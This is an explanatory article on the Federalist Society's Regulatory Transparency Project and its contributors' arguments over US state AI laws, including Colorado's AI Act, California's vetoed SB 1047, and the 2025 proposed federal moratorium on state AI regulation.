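# The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project on State AI Laws

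## The Regulatory Transparency Project and its 2022 warning about algorithm rules

The Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) is a programme of the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. It publishes papers, podcasts and videos about government regulation, and some of its contributors discuss enacted and proposed state laws on artificial intelligence. They began before states had passed many such laws. Colorado enacted its AI Act in 2024. Later that year, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and in 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer (2022), was therefore mostly a prediction.

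### The Society, the project and the disclaimer

Eugene Meyer led the Society from its founding in 1982 until December 2024, when it named Sheldon Gilbert, a lawyer at Walmart, as his successor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federalist Society names new CEO to lead influential judicial group* (2024). In the Federalist Society's *2024 Annual Report*, Meyer lists its principles as limited constitutional government, the separation of powers, the rule of law and individual freedom. He also distinguishes the Society, which he says explores ideas, from its members, many of whom engage in advocacy "on their own". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, does not accept that distinction. He told the Senate that the Society had three incarnations, only the first of them a debating society, and placed it at the centre of a "court-fixing scheme" (*The Federalist Society*, Congressional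 Record, 2019). His complaint was about the choice of federal judges, not RTP.

RTP began in 2016 by gathering lawyers and scholars into working groups, each on one field of regulation, and it published its first papers in the summer of 2017. Adam White, a member of the energy and environment group, described the project's purpose in the Washington Examiner's *The Federalist Society Convention* (2017). He saw two problems, both federal: old statutes that nobody has the political energy to reform, such as the Jones Act of 1920 on shipping, and very large new rules from federal agencies. On the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulatory Process* page, the working group likewise justifies its existence by the size of the federal code, which was more than 168,000 pages at the end of 2016. Although state law did not prompt the project, it was within RTP's remit, since the Federalist Society's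 *What is the Regulatory Transparency Project?* mentions federal, state and local policy.

The working groups write papers, and contributors also write posts for the Federalist Society's blog. On the Fourth Branch podcast (the "fourth branch" is a common nickname for the administrative agencies), experts discuss the pros and cons of regulations, according to the Society's page *RTP's Fourth Branch Podcast*. For 2024 the Society counted more than 185 RTP experts, 27 new podcasts, 28 new videos and 23 live events. The project's present status is a little unclear because the Society's *California v. EPA* page, which covers a September 2026 court ruling, describes RTP in the past tense, while its projects page, *Regulatory Transparency Project*, uses the present.

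RTP's work carries disclaimers. The one on Chilson and Thierer's paper states that the Federalist Society and RTP take no position on particular legal or policy matters and that the authors write in their personal capacities. *Government Regulation* (2017), an RTP paper by Beales, Brito and colleagues, warns readers not to attribute every view in it to each author. Contributor pages, such as the Federalist Society's *Pablo E. Carrillo*, say that a listing implies no endorsement.

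Because of the disclaimer, only a named person, not the Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP), can properly be cited as opposing a state's AI law. But the disclaimer does not make the project neutral in its choice of subjects. On its podcast page, RTP says it aims to draw attention to "the excesses of the administrative state", and a programme with that aim will probably attract more critics of a new regulation than defenders.

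### State law, federal law and the patchwork

American states have a general power to make laws for the people and businesses within their borders, while Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The most relevant here is its power over interstate commerce. Where Congress has not acted, each state may usually set its own rules for a product sold there. Where a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules already occupy the whole field. A patchwork is a set of differing state laws that a company operating nationally must obey at the same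 time. Some patchworks add little to compliance costs because a company that meets the strictest law also meets the rest. Costs are higher when the laws contradict each other or when each requires its own tests and paperwork.

### The argument of the 2022 paper

Chilson is a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Their paper, which RTP released on 2 November 2022, starts from two defaults for new software. Under "permissionless innovation", a company releases its product and is held responsible for any harm afterwards. Under precautionary regulation, it must first show that the product is safe or fair. Chilson and Thierer see the precautionary default in academic proposals for "unlawfulness by default", for certification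 of AI systems and for an "FDA for Algorithms", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. They object that such schemes treat software as "guilty until proven innocent". They add that an algorithm is any recipe of instructions for a computer, so loosely drafted rules for AI would cover computing in general. A narrower definition would address this second objection.

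From there they turn to the states, and predict that algorithm bills will proliferate and create "a patchwork of convoluted compliance regimes". Their examples are a mixed lot:

- Legislators in Colorado, Maryland, Missouri and Rhode Island had introduced bills to set up AI commissions or task forces. Arizona's legislature passed a bill for a study committee in 2022, and Governor Doug Ducey vetoed it. (Ducey had appeared on the RTP podcast with Thierer that May, as the Federalist Society's list of Thierer's contributions records.)
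- The attorney general of the District of Columbia proposed a bill in 2021 to make businesses prevent bias in automated decisions, and report and correct any they found.
- Washington's SB 5116 would have banned many uses of algorithmic systems by government bodies.
- Florida and Texas had advanced social media laws against what their sponsors called censorship. California's law on children's online safety required companies to assess data-protection risks before offering a new service that children were likely to use.

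Only some of these measures fit the charge of precautionary regulation. A study committee imposes no duty on developers, and SB 5116 applied to governments, not private firms. California's law comes closest because it imposes a duty before release, but as Chilson and Thierer describe it, that duty is to carry out an assessment, not to win approval. They do not identify any two bills that a company could not obey together, or estimate the cost of complying with several. Most of the bills had not become law by November 2022, so the patchwork was still a forecast.

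Two further objections are technical and would apply equally to a single national rule. The first concerns data. A machine-learning algorithm extracts patterns from examples, so the same algorithm trained on two employers' hiring records can produce two different screening tools. Chilson and Thierer conclude that nobody can judge an algorithm's fairness "absent the data inputs", and that a government certificate for an untrained algorithm would be meaningless. They are right about untrained algorithms, but their objection does not apply to a rule that tests the trained tool on real applicants and compares the results across groups.

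The other objection is that developers release new versions weekly or even daily, and a certification step inside that cycle would slow improvement "to the speed of government". How much this matters depends on what triggers the check. Requiring sign-off on every release would cripple many products. Audits at fixed intervals would avoid that problem, but they might describe a version that the company had already replaced.

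To illustrate compliance costs, Chilson and Thierer look to Europe, where the EU's AI Act was then a proposal. They cite a study for the European Commission that put the cost of setting up the required quality management system at $193,000 to $330,000, plus $71,400 a year for maintenance. The Commission works in euros and the paper shows no conversion, so the dollar signs may be a mistake. A quality management system is the set of written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The figures cover only this requirement, which the proposal applied only to high-risk systems, and a firm that already had such a system would have less to build. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of small and medium-sized firms, did not dispute the size of the costs and feared that because of them the law would "likely push SMEs out of the market". This evidence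 does not show what an American state bill would cost, but it does support the narrower point that a fixed cost of this kind weighs more on a small developer than on a large one.

Chilson and Thierer warn conservatives against Florida and Texas laws that would force platforms to disclose how their algorithms work. This is the most unexpected part of the paper, given its publisher. They cite a 2020 Pew survey in which 90% of Republicans thought it likely that social media sites censor political viewpoints, and they call some of the concerns behind the laws "understandable". But they argue that if the courts uphold the laws, liberals will use the precedents against property rights, religious freedom and corporate speech, which conservatives have spent decades defending in court. They also expect waves of frivolous lawsuits.

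In place of new mandates, they propose audits by professional bodies, consultancies and law firms, which companies would commission because it is good business. When something goes wrong, they would rely on tort law (under which an injured person can sue), contract law, consumer protection law and agencies' existing powers to recall products. For bias, they point to the "many layers" of anti-discrimination law already in force.

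Chilson and Thierer criticize federal proposals at least as much as state ones. They object to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require larger companies to assess their automated decisions about people and file the assessments with the FTC. They also object to several social media bills, a federal privacy bill, an FTC rulemaking and the Biden administration's proposed AI "Bill of Rights". They use "preemptive" to describe regulation in advance of harm, not the displacement of state law. They do not ask Congress to preempt the states, and their objection in 2022 was to the content of the rules, regardless of which government made them.

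### The case for impact assessments

Nine days later, on 11 November 2022, the journal *Patterns* published *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022), which took the opposite view of mostly the same bills. It was not a reply to Chilson and Thierer, but it addressed several of the same points as their RTP paper. *Obligations to assess* examined the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the EU proposal, a California bill on state purchasing (AB 13) and a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. All four would require someone to document a system's effects on people, beyond the error rates that engineers already track.

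They mainly argue that other forms of accountability need this record. An assessment sets out the expected trade-offs and gives regulators, companies and affected people a common set of facts to argue over. Without it, existing law is hard to apply. Oduro and colleagues observe that anti-discrimination law had not dealt with the particular ways algorithms discriminate, and that developers had no guidelines for telling whether their systems broke it. The New York law also requires employers to tell candidates that an automated tool will screen them. Relying on lawsuits would work poorly without this notice, because a rejected applicant who does not know that software made the decision is unlikely to sue over it.

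The usual American test for unintentional discrimination is the four-fifths rule. If a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.8, and the result is suspect. Oduro and colleagues acknowledge that the rule lacks a clear empirical grounding, and that the Algorithmic Accountability Act did not settle whether to use it or some other test. In Europe, many data-collection practices bar the demographic data needed for such a test. Oduro and colleagues also doubt that statistics alone can capture the harm to marginalised groups.

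Despite their tone, the two sides agreed that audits were useful and that no accepted measure of fairness existed. Chilson and Thierer therefore opposed writing fairness into law, since developers cannot comply with an aim that nobody can define. Oduro and colleagues thought developers, lawyers and affected communities would have to develop a measure together, and that a legal duty to assess would prompt them to do so. Neither side had much evidence in 2022, because the American laws in question were very new or had not yet passed.

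### From fairness to licensing

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony on AI regulation from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other witnesses. Senators floated a licensing regime that would require companies to get government permission for powerful AI systems. Ten days later, RTP released *Tech Roundup Episode 18*, a podcast episode with Chilson and Thierer. According to its published description, they discussed options ranging from voluntary industry efforts to licensing and a global regulator, and whether regulators already have the tools they need.

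Thierer and Chilson set out their position in writing on 5 June, in a post on the Society's blog titled *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They said the onslaught named in their earlier title had arrived, and counted more than 80 state and local bills, pending or enacted, to regulate or study AI. The rest of the post is about federal power. They first argue that a new agency needs a body of expertise that no existing agency has. They concede that all uses of AI share the same underlying technical knowledge, but argue that judging its risks in transport takes different knowledge from judging them in music or gaming, and that dozens of agencies already have that knowledge. They say an agency covering every use of AI would be a "shadow legislator".

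Their second argument is regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates. Established companies that help write the first rules gain if those rules raise their rivals' costs, and Thierer and Chilson thought open-source developers were especially exposed. They were struck by how "chummy" Altman and the senators had been. They also sharpened the 2022 case against mandatory audits by arguing that algorithm audits, unlike financial audits that check whether the numbers add up, require ranking values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, which have no correct order. Yet the post leaves more room for regulation than the paper did. They wanted regulators to look for serious risks that neither existing agencies nor industry norms address, and to fill those gaps, preferably by strengthening an agency that already knows the industry.

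The argument from expertise works best against a regulator of all AI. The senators were discussing powerful systems, and a body that licensed only those might need just the expertise in the technology they share. Supporters of licensing compared AI with other industries. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* sets the Thierer and Chilson post beside a passage from Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who point out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, took a middle position. They found that approval regulation, applied simplistically, fits the most advanced AI badly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain and many different actors are involved. But they thought that better testing and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could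 overcome some of these difficulties.

The licensing idea later resurfaced in a Republican administration. Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once "proven safe", like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded in a newsletter, not through RTP, and refers to the 2023 post as its authors' own work. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to reach registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model is often in use. Instead of licensing, it recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for cybersecurity defenders.

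## 2024 to early 2025: Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 1047

The bills Chilson and Thierer discussed in 2022 were mostly still pending. By autumn 2024, two legislatures had passed far more ambitious ones. Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, regulated software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September, would have regulated the most expensive AI models, whatever people used them for.

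### The Colorado act as signed

Colorado has since replaced the act, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The original, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was to take effect on 1 February 2026. Most of its duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, so a program that scores job applicants would usually count even if a recruiter made the final choice. Calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters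 and similar tools were excluded unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to guard consumers against algorithmic discrimination wherever the risk was known or could reasonably be foreseen. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment "or impact", so it covered unintentional discrimination too. A company that met the act's specific requirements gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that the company had not taken such care.

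The specific requirements for developers were mainly to disclose information. A developer had to tell deployers what type of data it had trained the system on, what the system's limitations were, how it had tested for discrimination, and how to use and monitor the system. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that one of them had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and known deployers.

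A deployer had more duties, including a risk management programme and an impact assessment, which it had to repeat every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and performance measures, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. The deployer had to keep the assessment and give it to the attorney general on request. It also had to tell the people affected about the system before the decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give them its principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

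Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it. The act set no penalty amounts but treated violations as deceptive trade practices under the state's existing consumer protection law. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

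Colorado's act was milder than the "FDA for Algorithms" that Chilson and Thierer had feared because it didn't require anyone to get the state's approval before releasing a product, though it did require paperwork before any harm occurred. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes it as the second major state AI consumer protection law in the US, after Utah's, and highlights its general duty of care as new.

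### SB 1047 as passed

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill targeted large AI models. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that adapted someone else's covered model through further training (fine-tuning) counted as a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

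The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

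Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it would also have needed an independent audit every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing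 clusters had to check the identity of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general could seek court orders, damages and civil penalties. Penalties for developers were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and applied only where the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the state about a breach, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, including one too small for its other provisions to cover.

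### A hiring tool and a $150 million model

If a firm with 30 employees sells software for ranking job applicants to a Colorado retailer with 400, the Colorado act treats the firm as a developer and the retailer as a deployer. Despite its size, the firm must take reasonable care, document the product, publish its summary and report discrimination, because the act's small-business exemption applies only to deployers. The retailer must run the risk program, complete the annual impact assessment and provide the notices and appeals. If it had fewer than 50 employees, it could skip the program and the assessment as long as it did not train the software on its own data, used it as the developer intended and gave applicants access to the developer's own assessment. It would still owe rejected applicants an explanation and an appeal. Under SB 1047, neither company would have duties as a developer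 unless the firm had spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

A laboratory that spends $150 million on the computing power for one model and exceeds 10^26 operations is subject to all of SB 1047's requirements, from the protocol before training to the annual audit. The maximum penalty is $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Its duties in Colorado do not depend on that spending. If the laboratory offers only a general chatbot, under a policy that forbids discriminatory content, its main duty is to tell users they are dealing with an AI where this is not obvious. If it markets the model to employers for screening applicants, it has the same developer duties as the firm with 30 employees.

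The laboratory could have obeyed both laws at once, though with more paperwork. This kind of patchwork is less damaging than one in which the laws contradict each other.

### Polis signs with reservations

SB 24-205 passed the Colorado House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis signed the bill but told lawmakers in a letter that he did so "with reservations." In the letter, quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he warned that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" could harm innovation and competition. He told reporters that the long delay before the act took effect left "ample time" for improvements.

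He also objected that laws against discrimination usually target intent, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". That overstates the law's novelty, because American employment law had a test for unintentional discrimination, the four-fifths rule, long before Colorado acted. The Democratic governor also asked Congress to override laws like the one he had just signed, which went further than anything in the 2022 RTP paper. R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes him as wanting a "cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens".

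### Newsom's veto

Newsom's reasons were quite different. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in AI risks with national security implications, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

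He objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

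The bill partly addressed the threshold problem by having a state agency update the computing thresholds every year from 2027. But the $100 million cost condition was set in the statute and could change only with inflation, so the agency could not have covered a model below that cost, however dangerous. Newsom was right about that gap. His point about basic functions is weaker, because the duties would have fallen on the company that built the model, and a shop using it to write product descriptions would have had nothing to file.

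Newsom's preferred test, based on what a system decides and where, is close to the one Colorado had adopted. Separate rules are needed to cover both a rejected job applicant and a model that helps someone build a weapon, because a rule about hiring and lending doesn't apply to weapons, or the reverse.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate. He argued that catastrophic threats might appear quickly, which is a reason not to wait for the evidence Newsom wanted but does not resolve the objection that the thresholds might miss the dangerous models.

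### RTP's coverage

RTP does not appear to have published a paper or blog post devoted to either law. Its main contribution is a podcast, the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 25*, from the early months of the second Trump administration. The guests were Dean Ball, Sunny Gandhi and Kevin Frazier, a law professor. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls him a prominent critic of SB 1047. Gandhi had led the work on SB 1047 at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. The episode description lists two topics: whether each state should have its own approach or large states "like California and Texas" should lead, and the need for public AI literacy.

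Although the project aims to publicise regulatory excess, it included in this episode someone who had campaigned for the most contested state AI bill of the year. One episode is too little to establish a pattern, and its description does not record who argued what.

Two Federalist Society panels covered related subjects. *AI Policy In President Trump's Second Term*, held while Trump was president-elect, featured Chilson, Thierer and Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, with Frazier as moderator. Its announced subject was federal policy in the executive branch and Congress. An earlier panel with Thierer, *AI Policy Roundup*, was mainly about an executive order, but its description includes the remark that the states had become "highly active in regulating AI".

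For more on either law one has to go to what contributors and their institutions published elsewhere.

### The argument over SB 1047

Ball also appeared with Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, and after the veto he joined Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication. In an earlier Lawfare interview, he said that under the version of the bill at the time, which later changed, companies would have to send safety certifications to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

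That version was closer to the licensing system that Thierer and Chilson had attacked in 2023. The final bill had no Frontier Model Division. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance, and it required developers to send their compliance statements to the attorney general. No official had to approve a model before its release, but the bill forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that misjudged the risk could face a lawsuit, so a cautious developer might have held a model back without being ordered to.

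Thierer and Chilson object that algorithm audits, unlike financial ones, depend on value judgements. That objection is weaker against SB 1047's annual audits. Much of an SB 1047 audit would have resembled a financial one, since the auditor would have had to check whether the company had followed its own written protocol. The objection still has some force on whether the company had also taken "reasonable care", which is a question of judgement.

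The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought critics exaggerated its demands. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he wrote that most of them amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. His *Guide to SB 1047* adds that the state could fine a developer only if its failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm, and could otherwise only seek a court order. The final text was somewhat tougher, since it also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety. The guide also explains that a developer stayed responsible for its model after someone else fine-tuned it cheaply. This matters most to companies that publish their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone can then modify a copy. As a concession to these companies, the bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

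### The argument over Colorado

R Street, Thierer's think tank, called Polis's letter a "cogent and accurate assessment" of the act's burdens. Its article argues that governments should first use existing agencies, rules and courts against discrimination, and that the act would start a "bureaucratic fishing expedition". It endorses Polis's complaint about regulating results regardless of intent, but the same passage says that AI rules should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes", which a ban on discriminatory results does. The two statements are consistent only if the real objection is to timing, because R Street would have agencies pursue discrimination that has happened, while Colorado required companies to look for it in advance.

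Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun that such discrimination was already happening in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums. Like New York City's hiring law, Colorado's act would have required that applicants be told software was involved. Nobody could sue under the act, but it left people's other legal claims untouched, so the notices might have made existing remedies more useful.

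R Street's other main point is that small AI providers, especially open-source ones, would struggle with the paperwork. Its example, the mandatory impact assessment, is not quite right, because deployers had to complete the assessment and developers only had to supply information for it. But the general point holds, because small developers had no exemption. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimated cost of around $20,000 per company in the first year, from a post for the American Enterprise Institute. That estimate is for a similar California rule on larger businesses, so it is only a rough guide to Colorado.

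The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, raised two further objections in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun. It said the act's definition of AI could describe all software. The definition was very broad, but most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems. The second objection, about appeals, is stronger. A consumer could appeal any adverse decision without first showing a sign of discrimination, so an employer with hundreds of applicants for each job might have faced many appeals.

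Some supporters thought the act too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised its enforcement provisions, small-business exemption and protection of trade secrets. He still thought it was about the best result available because, by his account, the bill derived from a template drafted by a company that sells HR software. Workday, which sells such software, told the newspaper that it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It welcomed the act and hoped other states would "align" with it.

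Workday's hope suggests a reply to the patchwork objection, which is that if every state copied the same text, a national company would in effect have one rule to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) notes that Colorado's bill closely followed a Connecticut bill that failed. R Street expected copies too, but thought they would start a patchwork of conflicting policies.

### Virginia and Texas

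Virginia's HB 2094 came closest to becoming a second law like Colorado's. The bill, which passed the legislature in early 2025, would have placed similar duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He argued, much as Chilson and Thierer had in 2022, that existing laws already protected consumers and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms. A week later, Thierer discussed the veto with Frazier on another Lawfare podcast, *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025). Around the same time, Ball discussed the same issues on *The State and Local AI Regulation Landscape with Dean Ball*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), including how a "fractured approach" would affect AI policy.

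In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024, with duties of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems much like Colorado's. In March 2025 he replaced it with a far narrower bill, which dropped most of the duties on private companies and became law that June. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The first version had followed Colorado's law in covering discrimination regardless of intent, the feature of that law that had troubled Polis most.

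## Mid-2025: the proposed moratorium and the dispute over federalism

While Texas legislators were narrowing their AI bill, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Governor Polis of Colorado, who had asked Congress to preempt laws like his own, supported the moratorium. The Senate removed it from the bill less than six weeks later.

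### What the moratorium would have barred

Frazier and Thierer (2025), two regular RTP contributors, wrote a guide to the proposal, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which R Street published. They explain that states, cities and counties could not have enforced laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. An ordinary credit score would seem to fit that definition. Federal law would have stayed in force and Congress could have added to it, but the moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

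The moratorium's exceptions would still have let a state make AI easier to deploy, simplify its permits or charge reasonable fees. Most importantly, a state could have imposed a requirement on AI if it imposed the same one on non-AI systems that did a comparable job. Frazier and Thierer call such laws "generally applicable" and argue that, together with federal laws, they would have kept AI from going unregulated. A state's ban on deceptive advertising, for example, would still have covered a company that advertised through a chatbot. Most of Colorado's AI Act would have been unenforceable because its duties applied only to AI.

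It was hard to tell which laws were general. The bill did not define "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that it was unclear whether the word covered general laws that affect AI only incidentally. They thought judges might read it narrowly, because courts often presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly says so. They suggest that, instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. But automated decision systems were one of the three things states could not regulate, so a lender might well have challenged that law too. A law that also covered human loan officers would have been safer.

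Opponents also worried about the common law, the judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue for negligence or over a defective product. Frazier and Thierer list these rules among the remedies that would survive the moratorium. Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, disagreed at a hearing that September (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court read a federal law's reference to state "requirements" as including common-law duties. He said Congress would therefore preempt those duties too unless it explicitly exempted them. Frazier and Thierer probably had the better reading, since a negligence rule that applies to toasters as well as chatbots looks general, but one more sentence in the bill could have settled the matter.

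### The defeat in the Senate

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one with 51 votes instead of the 60 often needed to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Opponents said that a ban on state laws was plainly such a provision. Supporters pointed to $500 million of AI spending in the same package and to the tax revenue that a more uniform national market might bring.

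Supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and made it a condition of new federal broadband funding, which tied it more closely to the budget, according to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to *The State of US AI Policy*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode with Thierer as a guest, discussed the bill's confusing language as one of the causes.

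The opposition was less uniform than the vote made it appear. According to the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who moved to strike the provision, said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. She objected to preempting state laws before passing federal ones, not to preemption itself. In November the Center for American Progress (2025), which had opposed the moratorium, attributed the provision's failure to how its drafters had fitted it to the reconciliation rules, and denied that nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

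### RTP's debate

On 28 May, between the House and Senate votes, the Regulatory Transparency Project released a podcast about the moratorium, listed on its *Emerging Technology* page as *Tech Roundup Episode 27* and subtitled "AI on the Senate Floor: Is it Time for a Moratorium?" The guests were Frazier, Thierer and Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The description in the R Street Institute's *AI on the Senate Floor* lists regulation, innovation and preemption as the subjects of debate but does not include who argued what. All three set out their views elsewhere that spring and summer.

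Brennen and his colleague Zeve Sanderson had already criticised the proposal, objecting that Congress was undermining the states' efforts "without offering federal legislation in its place" (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners*, 2025). In July Brennen told Lima-Strong, in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy* (2025), that people were confusing bills with laws. States had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year but had passed only a couple of dozen. Many of the previous year's laws were narrow, covering matters such as labels for deceptive political advertisements or money for university AI programmes.

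Frazier and Thierer cited the same thousand bills in explaining why Congress should step in.

### The patchwork argument, step by step

Frazier and Thierer begin with the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. A company must pay a lawyer to read a new law and an auditor to check its system, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose an annual audit costs $50,000. That is 5% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $1 million, and 0.0005% for a company that takes in $10 billion. If ten states each required their own audit at that price, the start-up would spend half its revenue on audits. Frazier and Thierer say that just two bills, New York's RAISE Act and a similar one in Illinois, would subject AI developers to separate reporting rules and regular outside audits.

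The calculation holds only if states refuse to accept each other's audits and their laws apply to small companies. Colorado's law did apply to small companies, but a law like SB 1047 would have covered almost none of them.

Large states make the problem worse. A company that cannot easily sell a different product in each state will build one that its largest strict market allows and sell it everywhere. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) calls this the "Sacramento Effect," after the "Brussels Effect" of European Union law. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), testimony from the September hearing, argues that AI is an extreme case. Training a frontier model takes months and a huge amount of computing power, so a laboratory cannot practically train one for each state.

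He is right about rules that determine what goes into training, but a company could have met most of Colorado's requirements without changing the model.

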